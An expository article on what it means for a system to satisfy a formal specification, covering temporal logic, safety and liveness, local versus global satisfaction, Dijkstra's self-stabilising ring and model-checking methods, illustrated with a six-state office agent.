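# What It Means for an AI System to Satisfy a Specification: Global and Local Evaluation

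## What are states, specifications and policies?

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, such as "the program never divides by zero" or "every request eventually gets an answer". Since the 1960s, computer scientists in the field of formal verification have looked for ways to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Researchers now ask whether AI systems meet theirs. To answer this, they need a mathematical description of the system and a language that can express the specification exactly. They must also decide at which of the system's states the specification must hold, since it can hold at one state and fail at another.

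Most early work concerned programs that take an input, compute and stop. A specification for such a program relates the input to the output. But an operating system has no final output; it must keep responding, and halting is a fault. In 1977, Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* adapted a logic of tenses to this kind of program, with operators for "always" and "at some time". Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, in their 2007 Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, credit Pnueli with the critical suggestion of using temporal logic for programs that run indefinitely.

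An AI agent that works through requests for days is more like an operating system than a program that stops. Software Engineering Daily's *Formal Methods as Agent Guardrails* (2026), an interview with Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services, discusses, among other topics, how to specify agent behaviour in temporal logic. Cook is not a neutral source, since his team laid the foundations of products that Amazon sells, but the logic he discusses is the one that Pnueli brought into the field.

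### A six-state agent

Take a software agent that does office jobs for one person. At any moment it is in one of six states:

- *idle*: the agent waits for a job. It starts here.
- *working*: it carries out the job.
- *asking*: it has a result and waits for the person's approval.
- *done*: the person has approved and the job is finished.
- *maintenance*: a special mode for technicians.
- *deleted*: the person's files are gone for good.

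The agent goes from idle to working, then to asking. If the person wants changes, it goes back to working. Otherwise it goes to done and then returns to idle. Maintenance leads to deleted, and deleted leads only to itself. No transition leads into maintenance, so an agent that starts in idle never reaches it.

A *structure* is the mathematical form of such a description. It consists of a set of states, a set of initial states (here only idle), a transition relation and a labelling. The transition relation contains every pair (s, t) where t can come directly after s. The labelling gives the basic facts that are true in each state. In this example, each state's label is its own name. Logicians call a structure a "model", which is easily confused with an AI model.

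Definitions differ on initial states. Pnueli's systems have exactly one. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) defines a structure with states, transitions and labels but no initial states, so any state can serve as a starting point. Both definitions are in use, and the choice between them affects what it means to claim that "the system" satisfies a formula.

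A *run* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by a transition. One run from idle repeats the cycle idle, working, asking, done forever. In another, the person is never content, and after idle the agent alternates between working and asking forever. Exactly one run starts from maintenance, and it moves to deleted and stays there. Clarke and colleagues require every state to have at least one successor, so a run can always continue. This is why deleted has a transition to itself.

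Whoever writes down a structure decides how much detail it has. Clarke and colleagues illustrate their method with two processes that compete for a shared resource, and they record only each process's moves between three regions of its code, not what happens inside a region. Pnueli notes that a single instruction can also be described in more or less detail. One programmer may treat "replace y by f(y)" as one step. Another, who worries that a second process could change y halfway through, may split it into a step that copies y into a temporary variable t and a step that computes f(t) and stores it in y. Only the finer description contains the states in which the interference takes place. Likewise, if the agent could damage a file while it works, a structure with a single state called "working" would not record the damage, and no formula about that structure could detect it.

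### Formulas and the states where they hold

The basic relation in this subject is "state s satisfies formula φ", written s ⊨ φ. When more than one structure is involved, logicians write M, s ⊨ φ to mean that φ is true at state s in structure M. The simplest formulas are labels, and a state satisfies a label if it carries that label. A state satisfies "not φ" if it does not satisfy φ, and "φ and ψ" if it satisfies both.

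Temporal operators extend this to what comes later. In computation tree logic, or CTL, the language of Clarke and colleagues, each operator has two letters. The first letter is A for all runs from the present state or E for at least one run. The second letter picks out the moments on those runs: X for the next state, G for every state, F for some state. This gives, among others:

- s ⊨ AX φ if φ holds at every state that can come directly after s;
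- s ⊨ AG φ if φ holds at every point of every run from s;
- s ⊨ EF φ if φ holds at some point of some run from s;
- s ⊨ AF φ if every run from s has a point at which φ holds.

The future includes the present, so a state that satisfies φ also satisfies EF φ, and a state that violates φ also violates AG φ. The letter G stands for "globally", which can mislead, because whether s satisfies AG φ depends only on the states that runs from s visit.

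The table gives the verdict on four formulas at each of the agent's states.

| State | AX working | AG not deleted | EF done | AF done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | true | true | true | false |
| working | false | true | true | false |
| asking | false | true | true | false |
| done | false | true | true | true |
| maintenance | false | false | false | false |
| deleted | false | false | false | false |

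"AX working" holds at idle because working is the only state that can come next. It fails at asking because done can also come next.

"AG not deleted" holds at idle, working, asking and done, because every run from these four states stays within them forever. At maintenance the files still exist, so "not deleted" is true, but "AG not deleted" is false because the only run from there goes to deleted next. "AG not deleted" is also false at deleted, because "not deleted" is already false there.

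"EF done" holds at idle because a run from there reaches done in three steps. It also holds at working, which is two steps from done, at asking, which is one step away, and at done itself. It fails at maintenance and deleted because no run from either state reaches done.

"AG not deleted" and "EF done" have the same truth value at all six states in this example, but only by coincidence. If an engineer removed the transition from asking to done, "EF done" would become false at idle, working and asking, while "AG not deleted" would keep its truth value at every state.

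The last column shows the difference between what is possible and what is inevitable. From idle the agent can finish a job, but on one run the person asks for changes forever, and that run makes "AF done" false. An engineer might object that no real person behaves like this. Clarke and colleagues address such objections with fairness, which means naming certain sets of states and letting A and E range only over runs that visit each set infinitely often. If only runs that visit done infinitely often count, "AF done" becomes true at idle. But no run from maintenance ever reaches done, so no fair run starts there, and a claim about all fair runs is true when there are none. Under this assumption "AG not deleted" is therefore true at maintenance, even though the files disappear one step later.

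Operators can also be nested. Emerson and colleagues give the example "AG EF start", which means that wherever the system gets to, it can still be restarted. The matching formula for the agent is "AG EF idle", which holds at the four states of the working loop and fails at maintenance and deleted. It is stronger than "EF idle" because idle must remain reachable at every later moment on every run.

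### Safety and liveness

Specifications fall into two broad kinds, which Leslie Lamport named *safety* and *liveness*. Safety concerns what a program is allowed to do, and liveness what it must eventually do. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls how he arrived at them in 1977. Ten years earlier, Robert Floyd had shown how to prove that a program gives the right result if it stops, and that it does stop. Lamport generalised both ideas because few of the algorithms that interested him were supposed to stop.

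Lamport later gave an exact definition of safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider gave one of liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). In both definitions, a property is a set of infinite sequences of states, and a system has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

A property P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Lamport puts this more plainly in *Session 9 Liveness*, where he says that a finite portion of an execution is enough to show that the execution violates the property. "The files are never deleted" is a safety property. On the run that starts in maintenance, an observer needs to see two states to know that the property has failed, and nothing that happens later can repair the failure.

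A safety property may also depend on the order of events. For example, the current state alone is not enough to determine whether a run has violated the property "The agent never reaches done without having asked first". Lamport adds a variable to the system, which in this case records whether the agent has asked since it last left idle. The property then becomes an *invariant*, a condition that is true in every state of every execution.

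P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation in P. For example, "the agent eventually reaches done" is a liveness property. The run on which the person asks for changes forever violates it, but no finite part of that run proves the violation, because the person could always approve at the next step.

The continuation in this definition may be any sequence of states, including one that the system's transitions do not permit. "Eventually done" is therefore still a liveness property even though this agent can never leave deleted. Whether a specification is a safety or liveness property does not depend on the system.

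Many useful specifications combine safety and liveness. "The agent reaches done, and the files survive until then" combines a safety property (no deletion before done) with a liveness property (the agent eventually reaches done). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property can be split this way. Their proof uses topology, but the split can be described without it. Given a property P, let C contain every sequence whose finite beginnings can each be continued to a sequence in P. C is a safety property that includes P. Let L contain every sequence except those in C but outside P. L is a liveness property, and P contains exactly the sequences that are in both C and L.

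Finally, L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If some continuation of the sequence lies in P, that continuation also lies in L. If none does, then no continuation lies in C, so all of them lie in L.

Neither kind of specification is much use alone. Lamport remarks that an algorithm can satisfy mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must never be in their critical sections at once, by never letting any process enter. Similarly, an agent that sits in idle forever satisfies every ban on deletion but finishes no work. A liveness property sets no deadline, so an agent required to eventually reach done satisfies the requirement even if it takes a thousand years.

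The classification does not cover "EF done". As Manolios and Trefler (2003) note, Alpern and Schneider work in the linear-time framework, in which a property is a set of single runs. "EF done" describes the set of runs as a whole, since it requires at least one of them to reach done. Emerson and colleagues point out that a formula of this form cannot be expressed as a requirement that each run must meet on its own.

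The six-state agent shows why. Suppose we again remove the transition from asking to done. Every remaining run from idle was also a run of the original agent, so the remaining runs still meet any requirement that all the original runs met. But "EF done" was true at idle before the change and is false after it. A specification such as "the person can always still stop the agent" also has this form. It requires an option to exist, whether or not anyone uses it.

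### Policies, rewards and values

The agent may move from the asking state to done or back to working, but the structure doesn't include the probability of either move. It also doesn't distinguish the agent's choices from the person's decisions. Researchers who study decisions under uncertainty, including those who train agents by reinforcement learning (learning from a numerical score), add both.

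The result is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action.

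Suppose that in the asking state the agent can either submit its result or withdraw it. If it submits, the person approves with probability one half and the agent moves to done; otherwise it goes back to working. If it withdraws, it always goes back to working. In every other state it has only one action, with the transitions given above. The reward is 1 for each step in done, −1 for each step in deleted and 0 elsewhere.

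The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from that state onwards. Since runs are infinite, the total may be infinite too, and the usual remedy is to multiply each later reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. The value V then satisfies, for every state s,

V(s) = R(s) + γ × (the expected value of V at the next state).

With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always submit", these equations give values of about 1.37 at idle, 1.52 at working, 1.69 at asking and 2.23 at done. The value rises as the next reward gets closer. The value is −10 at deleted, the discounted sum of −1 at every step forever, and −9 at maintenance. Under the policy "always withdraw", the value at idle drops to 0, but "AG not deleted" is true at idle under both policies because no choice of action can take the agent from idle to deleted.

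A value, like the truth of a formula, is defined for one state. To rate a policy with a single number, researchers usually average its values across states, weighting each by the probability that a run begins in that state. These probabilities form the *start distribution*. If every run begins in idle, "always submit" scores 1.37. If one run in ten begins in maintenance and the rest in idle, it scores about 0.33. If all six states are equally likely at the start, it scores about −2.03.

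## How does holding at one state differ from holding at every state?

The six-state agent satisfies "AG not deleted" at idle but not at maintenance, so the statement "the agent satisfies 'AG not deleted'" is incomplete without the states it covers. There are four common ways to specify them.

### Four readings

Take a structure M with a set of states S and a set of initial states I. "M satisfies φ" can mean:

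- *at a designated state*: someone picks a state s, and φ holds at s (local satisfaction);
- *at all initial states*: φ holds at every state in I (initial-state satisfaction);
- *at all reachable states*: φ holds at every state that some run from an initial state visits;
- *at all states*: φ holds at every state in S, reachable or not (global satisfaction).

Logicians usually start from local satisfaction. In *Global vs. Local in Basic Modal Logic*, de Rijke and Sturm take truth in a "pointed model" (a structure together with one chosen state) as the basic relation. Model checking usually uses initial-state satisfaction. In *Bounded model checking of infinite state systems*, Schuele and Schneider (2006) say that a structure satisfies a formula if the formula holds at every initial state of the structure.

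For the agent, whose only initial state is idle, the readings give these verdicts. The designated state in the table is done.

| Formula | At done | At all initial states | At all reachable states | At all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX working | false | true | false | false |
| AG not deleted | true | true | true | false |
| EF done | true | true | true | false |
| AF done | true | false | false | false |

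A formula that holds at all states also holds at all reachable states, and one that holds at all reachable states also holds at all initial states. Neither implication works in reverse. "AX working" holds at idle but fails at working, which is reachable. "AG not deleted" holds at the four reachable states but fails at maintenance and deleted. A designated state doesn't fit into this order, because anyone can pick a state where a formula happens to hold. For example, "AF done" is trivially true at done because the agent is already there.

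For formulas that begin with AG, the initial and reachable readings agree. For example, "AG not deleted" holds at idle exactly when "not deleted" holds at every state that a run from idle visits, and these are the reachable states. In general, AG φ holds at all initial states if and only if φ holds at all reachable states. An engineer can therefore write a safety requirement either as an AG formula about the initial states or as a plain condition on reachable states. Without the AG, the two readings can differ, as with the label "idle", which is true at the only initial state but false at the next one.

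Under the global reading, adding AG to a formula makes no difference. If φ holds at every state, it holds at every state along every run, so AG φ also holds at every state. Conversely, if AG φ holds at every state, so does φ, because AG φ at a state requires φ at that state. "AG not deleted" can therefore hold globally only if the structure contains no deleted state. This is usually too strong a requirement, since engineers include bad states in a structure to check whether the system can reach them.

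The initial-state and reachable-state readings depend on the choice of I. Suppose technicians sometimes boot the agent directly into maintenance, so that I contains both idle and maintenance. The transitions are unchanged, but all six states are now reachable, and "AG not deleted" fails under the initial-state reading. If every state can be a starting point, as in the structures of Clarke and colleagues, then initial-state, reachable-state and global satisfaction are the same.

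Găină (2024), in *Foundations of logic programming in hybrid-dynamic quantum logic*, defines local satisfaction, where a sentence holds at one state, and global satisfaction, where it holds at every state. He places global satisfaction at the core of formal verification because engineers describe hardware and software with sets of sentences that must hold globally. But he uses local satisfaction to state the correctness of superdense coding, a protocol in which Alice sends Bob two classical bits by passing him one quantum bit. The structure has infinitely many states, one for each vector in the space that describes a pair of quantum bits. The protocol works because the pair starts in one particular entangled state, and the correctness claim is about that state only. A global claim would say that the protocol works from any state of the pair, which is false. So the sentences that describe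 a system may have to hold at every state even if the requirement on its result applies only at the starting state.

### Other meanings of "global"

The "globally" of AG and the term "global model checking" are both easy to confuse with global satisfaction. The "globally" of AG covers only the runs from a single state, while global model checking is a type of algorithm. Schuele and Schneider explain that a global procedure first computes all the states that satisfy the formula and then checks whether the initial states are among them, whereas a local procedure checks the initial states directly. Both procedures determine whether the formula holds at the initial states. A tool can therefore run global model checking on a formula containing "globally" and report success even though the formula fails at some states of the structure, as would happen with "AG not deleted".

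### When a formula and its negation both fail

At a single state, exactly one of φ and "not φ" holds, but neither holds globally if φ holds at some states and not at others. So when φ does not hold globally, it does not follow that "not φ" does.

A formula and its negation can both fail to hold globally. In the agent example, "AG not deleted" fails globally because it is false at maintenance and deleted. Its negation is equivalent to "EF deleted", which is true at those two states but false at idle, working, asking and done. The opposite of "φ holds at every state" is "φ fails at some state", so one bad state is enough to establish it. An engineer who finds the failure at maintenance still doesn't know whether the formula holds for an agent that starts in idle.

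Under initial-state satisfaction, a system also fails both a formula and its negation whenever the formula holds at one initial state but not at another. For example, if idle and maintenance are both in I, the system fails "AG not deleted" and its negation, "EF deleted".

Even with a single initial state, a system can satisfy neither a formula nor its negation. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula describes one run, and a system satisfies the formula if every run from every initial state does. The agent doesn't satisfy "eventually done", because on one run the person asks for changes forever. It doesn't satisfy the negation, "never done", either, because on other runs the person approves. CTL has separate formulas for "some run never reaches done" and "no run reaches done". At idle, the first, "not AF done", is true, and the second, "AG not done", is false.

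### Local and global consequence

The choice between one state and all states also affects what follows from what. Suppose an engineer has established a set of premises Γ and wants to derive φ. Wen (2019), in *Modal Logic via Global Consequence*, sets out two definitions:

- φ is a *local consequence* of Γ if φ holds at every state, in every structure, at which all of Γ hold;
- φ is a *global consequence* of Γ if φ holds at every state of every structure in which all of Γ hold at every state.

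Every local consequence is also a global one. If the premises hold at all states of a structure, they hold at each state, so the conclusion also holds at each state. If there are no premises, the two definitions agree, because both require φ to hold at every state of every structure.

Local and global consequence also agree if neither the premises nor the conclusion contains operators such as "in every next state". Suppose such premises hold at some state while the conclusion fails there. If we give every other state the same labels, the premises hold throughout the structure and the conclusion still fails. This explains why one notion of consequence is enough for ordinary propositional reasoning, as Wen also suggests.

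The standard example of a difference is the step from ψ to AX ψ, which means "ψ holds in every next state". AX ψ is a global consequence of ψ, because if ψ holds at every state, it holds at whatever state comes next. It is not a local consequence, as a system with only two states, maintenance and deleted, shows. Maintenance leads only to deleted, and deleted leads only to itself. If ψ is "not deleted", then ψ is true at maintenance, but AX ψ is false there because the only next state is deleted.

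In proof systems for modal logic, the step from ψ to AX ψ is called the *rule of necessitation*. *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic* (Wen 2020) lists misunderstanding this rule among four common errors, and attributes it to not distinguishing necessitation from modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ". If both premises of modus ponens hold at a state, its conclusion holds there too, but necessitation is safe only if its premise holds at every state. For example, an engineer who applies necessitation to the fact that a log file is empty at startup will conclude that it is still empty after the first step, even if that step writes to it.

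For the same reason, a global consequence doesn't always give a valid "if ... then" formula. Găină points out that φ follows globally from Γ whenever "Γ implies φ" is valid, but that the reverse can fail. For example, "not deleted in every next state" follows globally from "not deleted", but the formula "if not deleted, then AX not deleted" is false at the maintenance state.

Local consequence can nevertheless reproduce global consequence if we strengthen the premises. Replace each premise ψ with the infinite list

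ψ, AX ψ, AX AX ψ, AX AX AX ψ, ...

so that ψ holds now, after one step, after two steps and so on. Then φ follows globally from the original premises if and only if it follows locally from the longer list. Wen's proof has two halves.

Suppose first that φ does not follow locally from the list. Then some structure has a state s at which the whole list holds and φ fails. We can delete every state that no run from s can reach. Each remaining state is some number of steps from s, so the original premises hold there because the whole list holds at s. The smaller structure therefore satisfies the premises globally. But φ still fails at s, because its truth there does not depend on the deleted states. So φ does not follow globally from the premises.

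For the other half, suppose that φ does not follow globally. Then some structure satisfies the premises at every state, but φ fails at some state s. Since the premises hold at every state, they also hold any number of steps after s, so the whole list holds at s. But φ fails at s, so it does not follow locally from the list.

In their introduction, de Rijke and Sturm swap "local" and "global" in both claims. They write that AX ψ follows from ψ locally but not globally, and they reverse the result about prefixes in the same way. The example of maintenance and deleted shows that this must be a slip.

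The first half of the proof requires the smaller structure to be among those under consideration. It is if we consider all structures, or all those in which every state has a successor, but it may not be if we reason about one fixed system. Suppose we consider only the six-state agent. "Not deleted" fails at one of its states, so no structure under consideration satisfies this premise globally, and every conclusion follows from it, even "done". At idle, however, "not deleted" holds now and after any number of steps, while "done" is false. Wen therefore proves the theorem for classes of frames (structures without their labels) that contain, along with each frame, the part reachable from any of its states. He also gives a two-state counterexample for other classes and notes that an earlier textbook had claimed the equivalence for all classes.

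In CTL, the single formula AG ψ can replace the infinite list, since ψ holds throughout every run from s exactly when it holds after every number of steps. Wen states a version of the equivalence with an operator of this kind for every class of frames. That is too general, because his counterexample also refutes this version.

### How a formula at one state can cover all states

The proof relied on the fact that states unreachable from s do not affect what is true at s. Logicians make this precise with *bisimulation*, a way of pairing the states of two structures. Paired states must carry the same labels, and whenever one has a transition to some state, the other must have a transition to a state paired with that state. De Rijke and Sturm use the standard result that paired states satisfy the same modal formulas.

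Removing maintenance and deleted from the six-state agent leaves a four-state version with idle, working, asking and done. Each of these states has the same labels and outgoing transitions in both structures, so idle satisfies the same modal formulas in both. It also satisfies the same CTL formulas, because exactly the same runs start from idle. Checking the agent at idle therefore cannot reveal whether maintenance exists or what happens there.

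The global reading takes maintenance into account and can rule states out, but it cannot require a state to exist. Suppose some formula held globally exactly when the structure contains a state labeled "deleted". The six-state agent contains such a state, so it would satisfy the formula at all six states. By the pairing above, the formula would then also hold at all four states of the smaller version, which has no deleted state, so no such formula exists. This is one case of a general result by de Rijke and Sturm, who determine exactly which classes of structures modal formulas can define under the global reading.

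The logicians Goranko and Passy studied an operator that removes both limits, the *universal modality*. Logicians often write it A, but CTL already uses that letter, so the name "everywhere" is clearer:

s ⊨ everywhere φ if φ holds at every state of the structure.

The truth of "everywhere φ" does not depend on the state s at which it is evaluated. "Everywhere not deleted" is false at idle in the six-state agent and true at idle in the four-state version, so it distinguishes two structures that no CTL formula at idle could. "Somewhere φ" is short for "not everywhere not φ", so "somewhere deleted" expresses the claim that a state satisfying "deleted" exists, which no CTL formula at idle could express.

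With this operator, global satisfaction is a special case of local satisfaction, because φ holds globally if and only if "everywhere φ" holds at any given state. Global consequence also reduces to local consequence. φ follows globally from Γ exactly when φ follows locally from the premises "everywhere ψ" for each ψ in Γ. Wen gives this equivalence for every class of frames. It needs no extra condition because "everywhere" covers the unreachable states, so the proof does not have to delete them.

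"Everywhere" is stronger than AG. At idle, AG covers the four states of the working loop, while "everywhere" covers all six states. Adding an unreachable state to the description can make an "everywhere" formula false at idle, but it cannot make a CTL formula false there.

### Anchoring validity at the initial state

In temporal logic for programs, the question arose as a choice about what "valid" should mean. Every execution in Pnueli's 1977 framework begins in the system's initial state, but that doesn't determine whether a formula must hold only at that state or at every state of the execution.

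In earlier versions of their proof method, Zohar Manna and Pnueli used what logicians now call the *floating* definition, under which a formula was valid for a program if it held at every position of every computation. In 1989 they switched to an *anchored* definition, under which the formula has to hold only at the first position of every computation. The floating definition corresponds to the reachable-state reading and the anchored one to the initial-state reading, except that the formulas describe positions in a computation rather than states.

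The change affects what a specification has to state explicitly. For the agent, the formula "idle" is valid in the anchored sense, because every run starts idle, but invalid in the floating sense. "Not deleted" is valid in both senses, but in the anchored sense it only requires that the files exist at the start. An engineer who wants to require that they are never deleted has to write "always not deleted". In general, φ is valid in the floating sense exactly when "always φ" is valid in the anchored sense.

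The choice of definition also affects proofs. Under the floating definition, if φ is valid for a program, then "always φ" is valid for it too. That inference fails under the anchored definition, as "idle" shows, because it applies the rule of necessitation to a fact about one position.

The definitions also disagree about when two formulas mean the same, provided the language can refer to the past. Compare these:

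- "asking until done": the agent reaches done, and is in asking at every moment from now until then;
- "eventually done, with only asking or done up to that moment", where "up to that moment" includes the past.

The two formulas agree at the first position of any run, because there is no past, but they can differ later. On the run idle, working, asking, done, the formula "asking until done" is true at the third position. The other formula is false there, because the agent was in the idle and working states earlier.

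Agreement at the first position is enough for comparing two complete specifications, since that is where they have to hold, but it isn't enough for replacing part of a formula. For example, putting "eventually" in front of each of the two formulas above gives different results at the start of the same run. "Eventually (asking until done)" is true, because "asking until done" holds at the third position. The version with the other formula is false, because the run began in idle and no later position can change that.

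### Systems that must work from every state

For most programs, unreachable states don't matter, and a requirement that covers them is needlessly strict. They do matter when something outside the system's own transitions, such as a fault that corrupts its memory, can put it in an arbitrary state. The system can then enter states classed as unreachable, because the transition relation does not include the fault.

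In *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, Dijkstra (1974) studies this requirement for networks of processes that take turns. He divides the network's states into legitimate and illegitimate ones. Designers usually start the network in a legitimate state and make sure that no step leaves the legitimate set. But Dijkstra remarks that all the designs he knew with distributed control could stay illegitimate forever once they entered an illegitimate state. He calls a system *self-stabilising* if, whatever state it starts in and whichever process moves next, some process can always move and the system reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves.

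The difficulty is that each process knows only its own state and those of its neighbours, while legitimacy is a condition on all of them together. Dijkstra writes that whether any non-trivial system of this kind could exist had long been an open question. One of his solutions arranges the processes in a ring. A small version has three machines, A, B and C, each of which stores the number 0, 1 or 2:

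- A may move if its number equals C's. It then adds 1 to its number, with 2 becoming 0.
- B may move if its number differs from A's. It then copies A's number.
- C may move if its number differs from B's. It then copies B's number.

A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move. From 000, only A may move, which gives 100. Then only B may move, which gives 110, and then only C, which gives 111. The turn keeps going round the ring in this way.

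Now suppose a fault changes the numbers to 010. All three machines may move, but any single move leads to a legitimate state. A's move gives 110, B's gives 000 and C's gives 011. From 020, A's move gives 120, where B and C may both move, and either of those moves leads to a legitimate state. Of the ring's 27 states, 15 are legitimate, and each of the other 12 leads to a legitimate state within two moves, whichever machines move.

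In CTL, the requirement is that "AF AG legitimate" holds at all 27 states, meaning that every run from any of them reaches a point after which the ring stays legitimate. The condition "legitimate" itself fails at twelve of these states. Requiring correct behaviour from every state therefore allows some states to be illegitimate, as long as they all lead back to legitimate ones.

A check from the initial state cannot establish this. A run that starts in 000 visits only nine of the 27 states, all of them legitimate, so "AG legitimate" holds at 000. It would still hold there if someone changed the rules so that a ring in 010 stayed there forever.

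The six-state agent isn't self-stabilising, since no run leaves the deleted state. If an engineer kept a backup and replaced the loop at deleted with a transition to idle, "AF AG not deleted" would hold at all six states. "AG not deleted" would still fail at maintenance, because the files would disappear for one step before the agent restored them. Without a backup, no change to the agent's behaviour after the deletion can help, so the only protection is to keep the agent out of maintenance.

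## How does a model checker decide each question?

For the six-state agent, a person can check "AG not deleted" by looking at the transitions. For larger structures, engineers use a *model checker*, a program that determines whether a formula holds in a given structure. It can do this globally, by computing the answer for every state, or locally, by starting from the initial states. A third method, induction, examines short stretches of transitions instead of whole runs. On a finite structure, each method can settle whether "AG not deleted" holds, but on an infinite one, whether the computation ends can depend on the method.

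### Global model checking

The global method computes the formula's *satisfaction set*, the set of all states at which it holds. A state satisfies AG φ exactly when it satisfies φ and all its successors satisfy AG φ. The satisfaction set Z of AG φ is therefore a solution of the equation

Z = the states that satisfy φ and whose successors are all in Z.

A solution is called a *fixpoint*, because applying the right-hand side to it gives the same set back. The equation can have several solutions. The empty set is always one, since every state has a successor and no successor is in the empty set. The satisfaction set of AG φ is the largest solution. To find it, the model checker starts with all the states and applies the right-hand side until the set stops shrinking. For "AG not deleted" this takes three rounds:

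1. Deleted drops out of the six states because it violates "not deleted". Five states remain.
2. Maintenance drops out because its successor, deleted, is no longer in the set. Four states remain.
3. Idle, working, asking and done have successors only among themselves, so nothing changes and the computation stops.

The model checker then tests whether the set contains every initial state. It contains idle, the only initial state, so the agent passes. The same set decides the other readings, since it contains every reachable state but not every state of the structure.

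For EF the computation runs in the other direction. A state satisfies "EF done" if it is done or if some successor satisfies "EF done". The set of all six states solves this equation, even though deleted cannot reach done, because deleted is its own successor. The satisfaction set is the smallest solution, so the model checker starts with the empty set and adds done, asking, working and idle, in that order, one per round. It stops there because neither maintenance nor deleted has a transition into this set.

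A model checker evaluates a nested formula from the inside out, with one computation per operator. For "AG EF idle", it first finds the four states that satisfy "EF idle". It then treats "EF idle" as a label on those states and computes the set of states that satisfy "AG EF idle".

### Local model checking

The local method begins with a goal, such as "idle satisfies AG not deleted", and breaks it into smaller goals. The resulting tree of goals is called a *tableau*. The rule for AG uses the same fact as the global method, but applies it to one state at a time:

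To prove that s satisfies AG φ, prove that s satisfies φ and that every successor of s satisfies AG φ.

At idle, the rule produces the goals "idle satisfies not deleted", which is true, and "working satisfies AG not deleted". Working leads to asking in the same way. Asking has two successors, so the rule produces one goal for working and one for done. The goal for working has already occurred higher up on this branch, so the model checker closes the branch as a success. Done leads back to idle, whose goal has also occurred before, so this branch closes too. No goals remain, so the proof is complete. The model checker has visited four states and never generated maintenance or deleted.

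For AG φ, a repeated goal counts as success because a violation is always a finite path to a bad state, and going round a loop adds no new states to that path. For "AF done", a repeated goal counts as failure because the branch idle, working, asking, working describes the run on which the person asks for changes forever. Schuele and Schneider trace this difference to the kind of fixpoint involved, since largest fixpoints allow infinite recursion and smallest fixpoints require it to end.

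The local method can also stop early when a formula fails. If the designated state is maintenance, the model checker finds the violation of "AG not deleted" after examining two states. It can return the path from maintenance to deleted as a counterexample without computing anything about the other four states.

### What the two methods cost

Schuele and Schneider note that both methods have essentially the same worst-case complexity on finite structures. For CTL, the algorithm of Clarke and colleagues takes time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states and transitions. The number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system's description, so a program with thirty yes/no variables can have more than a billion states.

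In practice, the running times of local and global model checkers can differ a lot. A local model checker generates transitions on demand and can skip parts of the formula that don't affect the answer. A global one usually has to build the complete transition relation first, but if it can do so efficiently, it may be much faster because it processes whole sets of states at once.

It usually stores these sets as *binary decision diagrams*, or BDDs. A BDD represents a set by a sequence of tests on the variables and merges identical parts. For example, the set of states in which the first of a hundred variables is 0 needs only one test, although it contains 2⁹⁹ states. Biere, Clarke and Zhu (1998), in *Combining Local and Global Model Checking*, write that such methods made it possible to verify systems with more than 10²⁰ states. But the diagrams grow exponentially for most formulas, and also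 for ordinary operations such as binary multiplication. A tool based on BDDs may therefore handle a very large system but fail on a small one.

The global method also spends time on states that no run from an initial state visits, because it works backwards from successors to predecessors. On the agent, it had to process the states deleted and maintenance to remove them. In Dijkstra's ring of three machines, a run from 000 visits only nine of the 27 states, but a backward search would start from all 27. Biere and colleagues give this as one reason tools that visit states one by one often outperform BDD-based tools on communication protocols.

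One remedy is to search forwards with sets of states. Starting from idle, the search adds working, asking and done, then stops. Henzinger, Kupferman and Qadeer, in *From Pre-historic to Post-modern Symbolic Model Checking*, show that if the shortest path to a violation of a safety property has m steps, forward search finds it before exploring any state more than m steps from the start. They also prove that forward search can check every LTL formula, but not every CTL formula. Forward search classifies states by how runs reach them, so it cannot distinguish two states that have the same label and are reached in the same ways, even though they may have different futures. For example, it cannot check a formula that requires a run on which every state has a possible next state with a given label.

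Henzinger and colleagues timed forward and backward searches on a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable channel. With at most two unacknowledged messages at a time, the forward search took less than 20 seconds and the backward search took 222 seconds. This result comes from a single protocol, and it doesn't compare local with global model checking because both searches work with sets of states.

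### Combining local and global search

Biere and colleagues combine the two methods by placing a set of states, instead of a single state, in each goal of the tableau. The search still moves forwards from the initial states, but a BDD can represent each set.

The algorithm looks for a run that violates the specification, which for the agent is a run from idle that eventually reaches deleted. Each goal has two cases: deleted holds now, or the run reaches deleted from a later state. The first case fails at idle, so the search moves to the set {working} and then to {asking}. The next set is {working, done}. Since {working} has already occurred, a *split rule* separates it from {done}, and only {done} needs further work. Its successor is idle, which has also occurred. The search has found no violating run, so "AG not deleted" holds at idle.

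The split rule also limits the number of goals. A structure with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, and without splitting, the tableau could contain exponentially many of them. The algorithm splits sets so that any two that occur with the same formulas are either disjoint or nested. Biere and colleagues prove that at most 2n non-empty sets can satisfy this condition. The tableau's size is therefore proportional to the number of states, although it can still grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

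They illustrate the possible gain with a chain of 1,000 states. The first state leads to itself and to the second, and the chain then continues to the last state, the only one without the label p. The question is whether some run from the first state stays in states labelled p forever. The combined method computes the successors of the first state, finds that the first state is one of them, and stops. The standard global method removes states one after another from the far end of the chain and needs 1,000 such computations. But the example suits the combined method, and the paper reports no experiments. They write that they "still need to show that it works in practice".

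### Proof by induction

To prove by induction that a condition holds at every reachable state, an engineer shows two things:

- *base case*: the condition holds at every initial state;
- *induction step*: every transition from a state where the condition holds leads to another state where it holds.

A condition that passes both checks is an *inductive invariant*. "Not deleted" is true at every reachable state of the agent, but it isn't inductive. It passes the base case because idle is not deleted, but it fails the induction step because it is true at maintenance and false at maintenance's successor.

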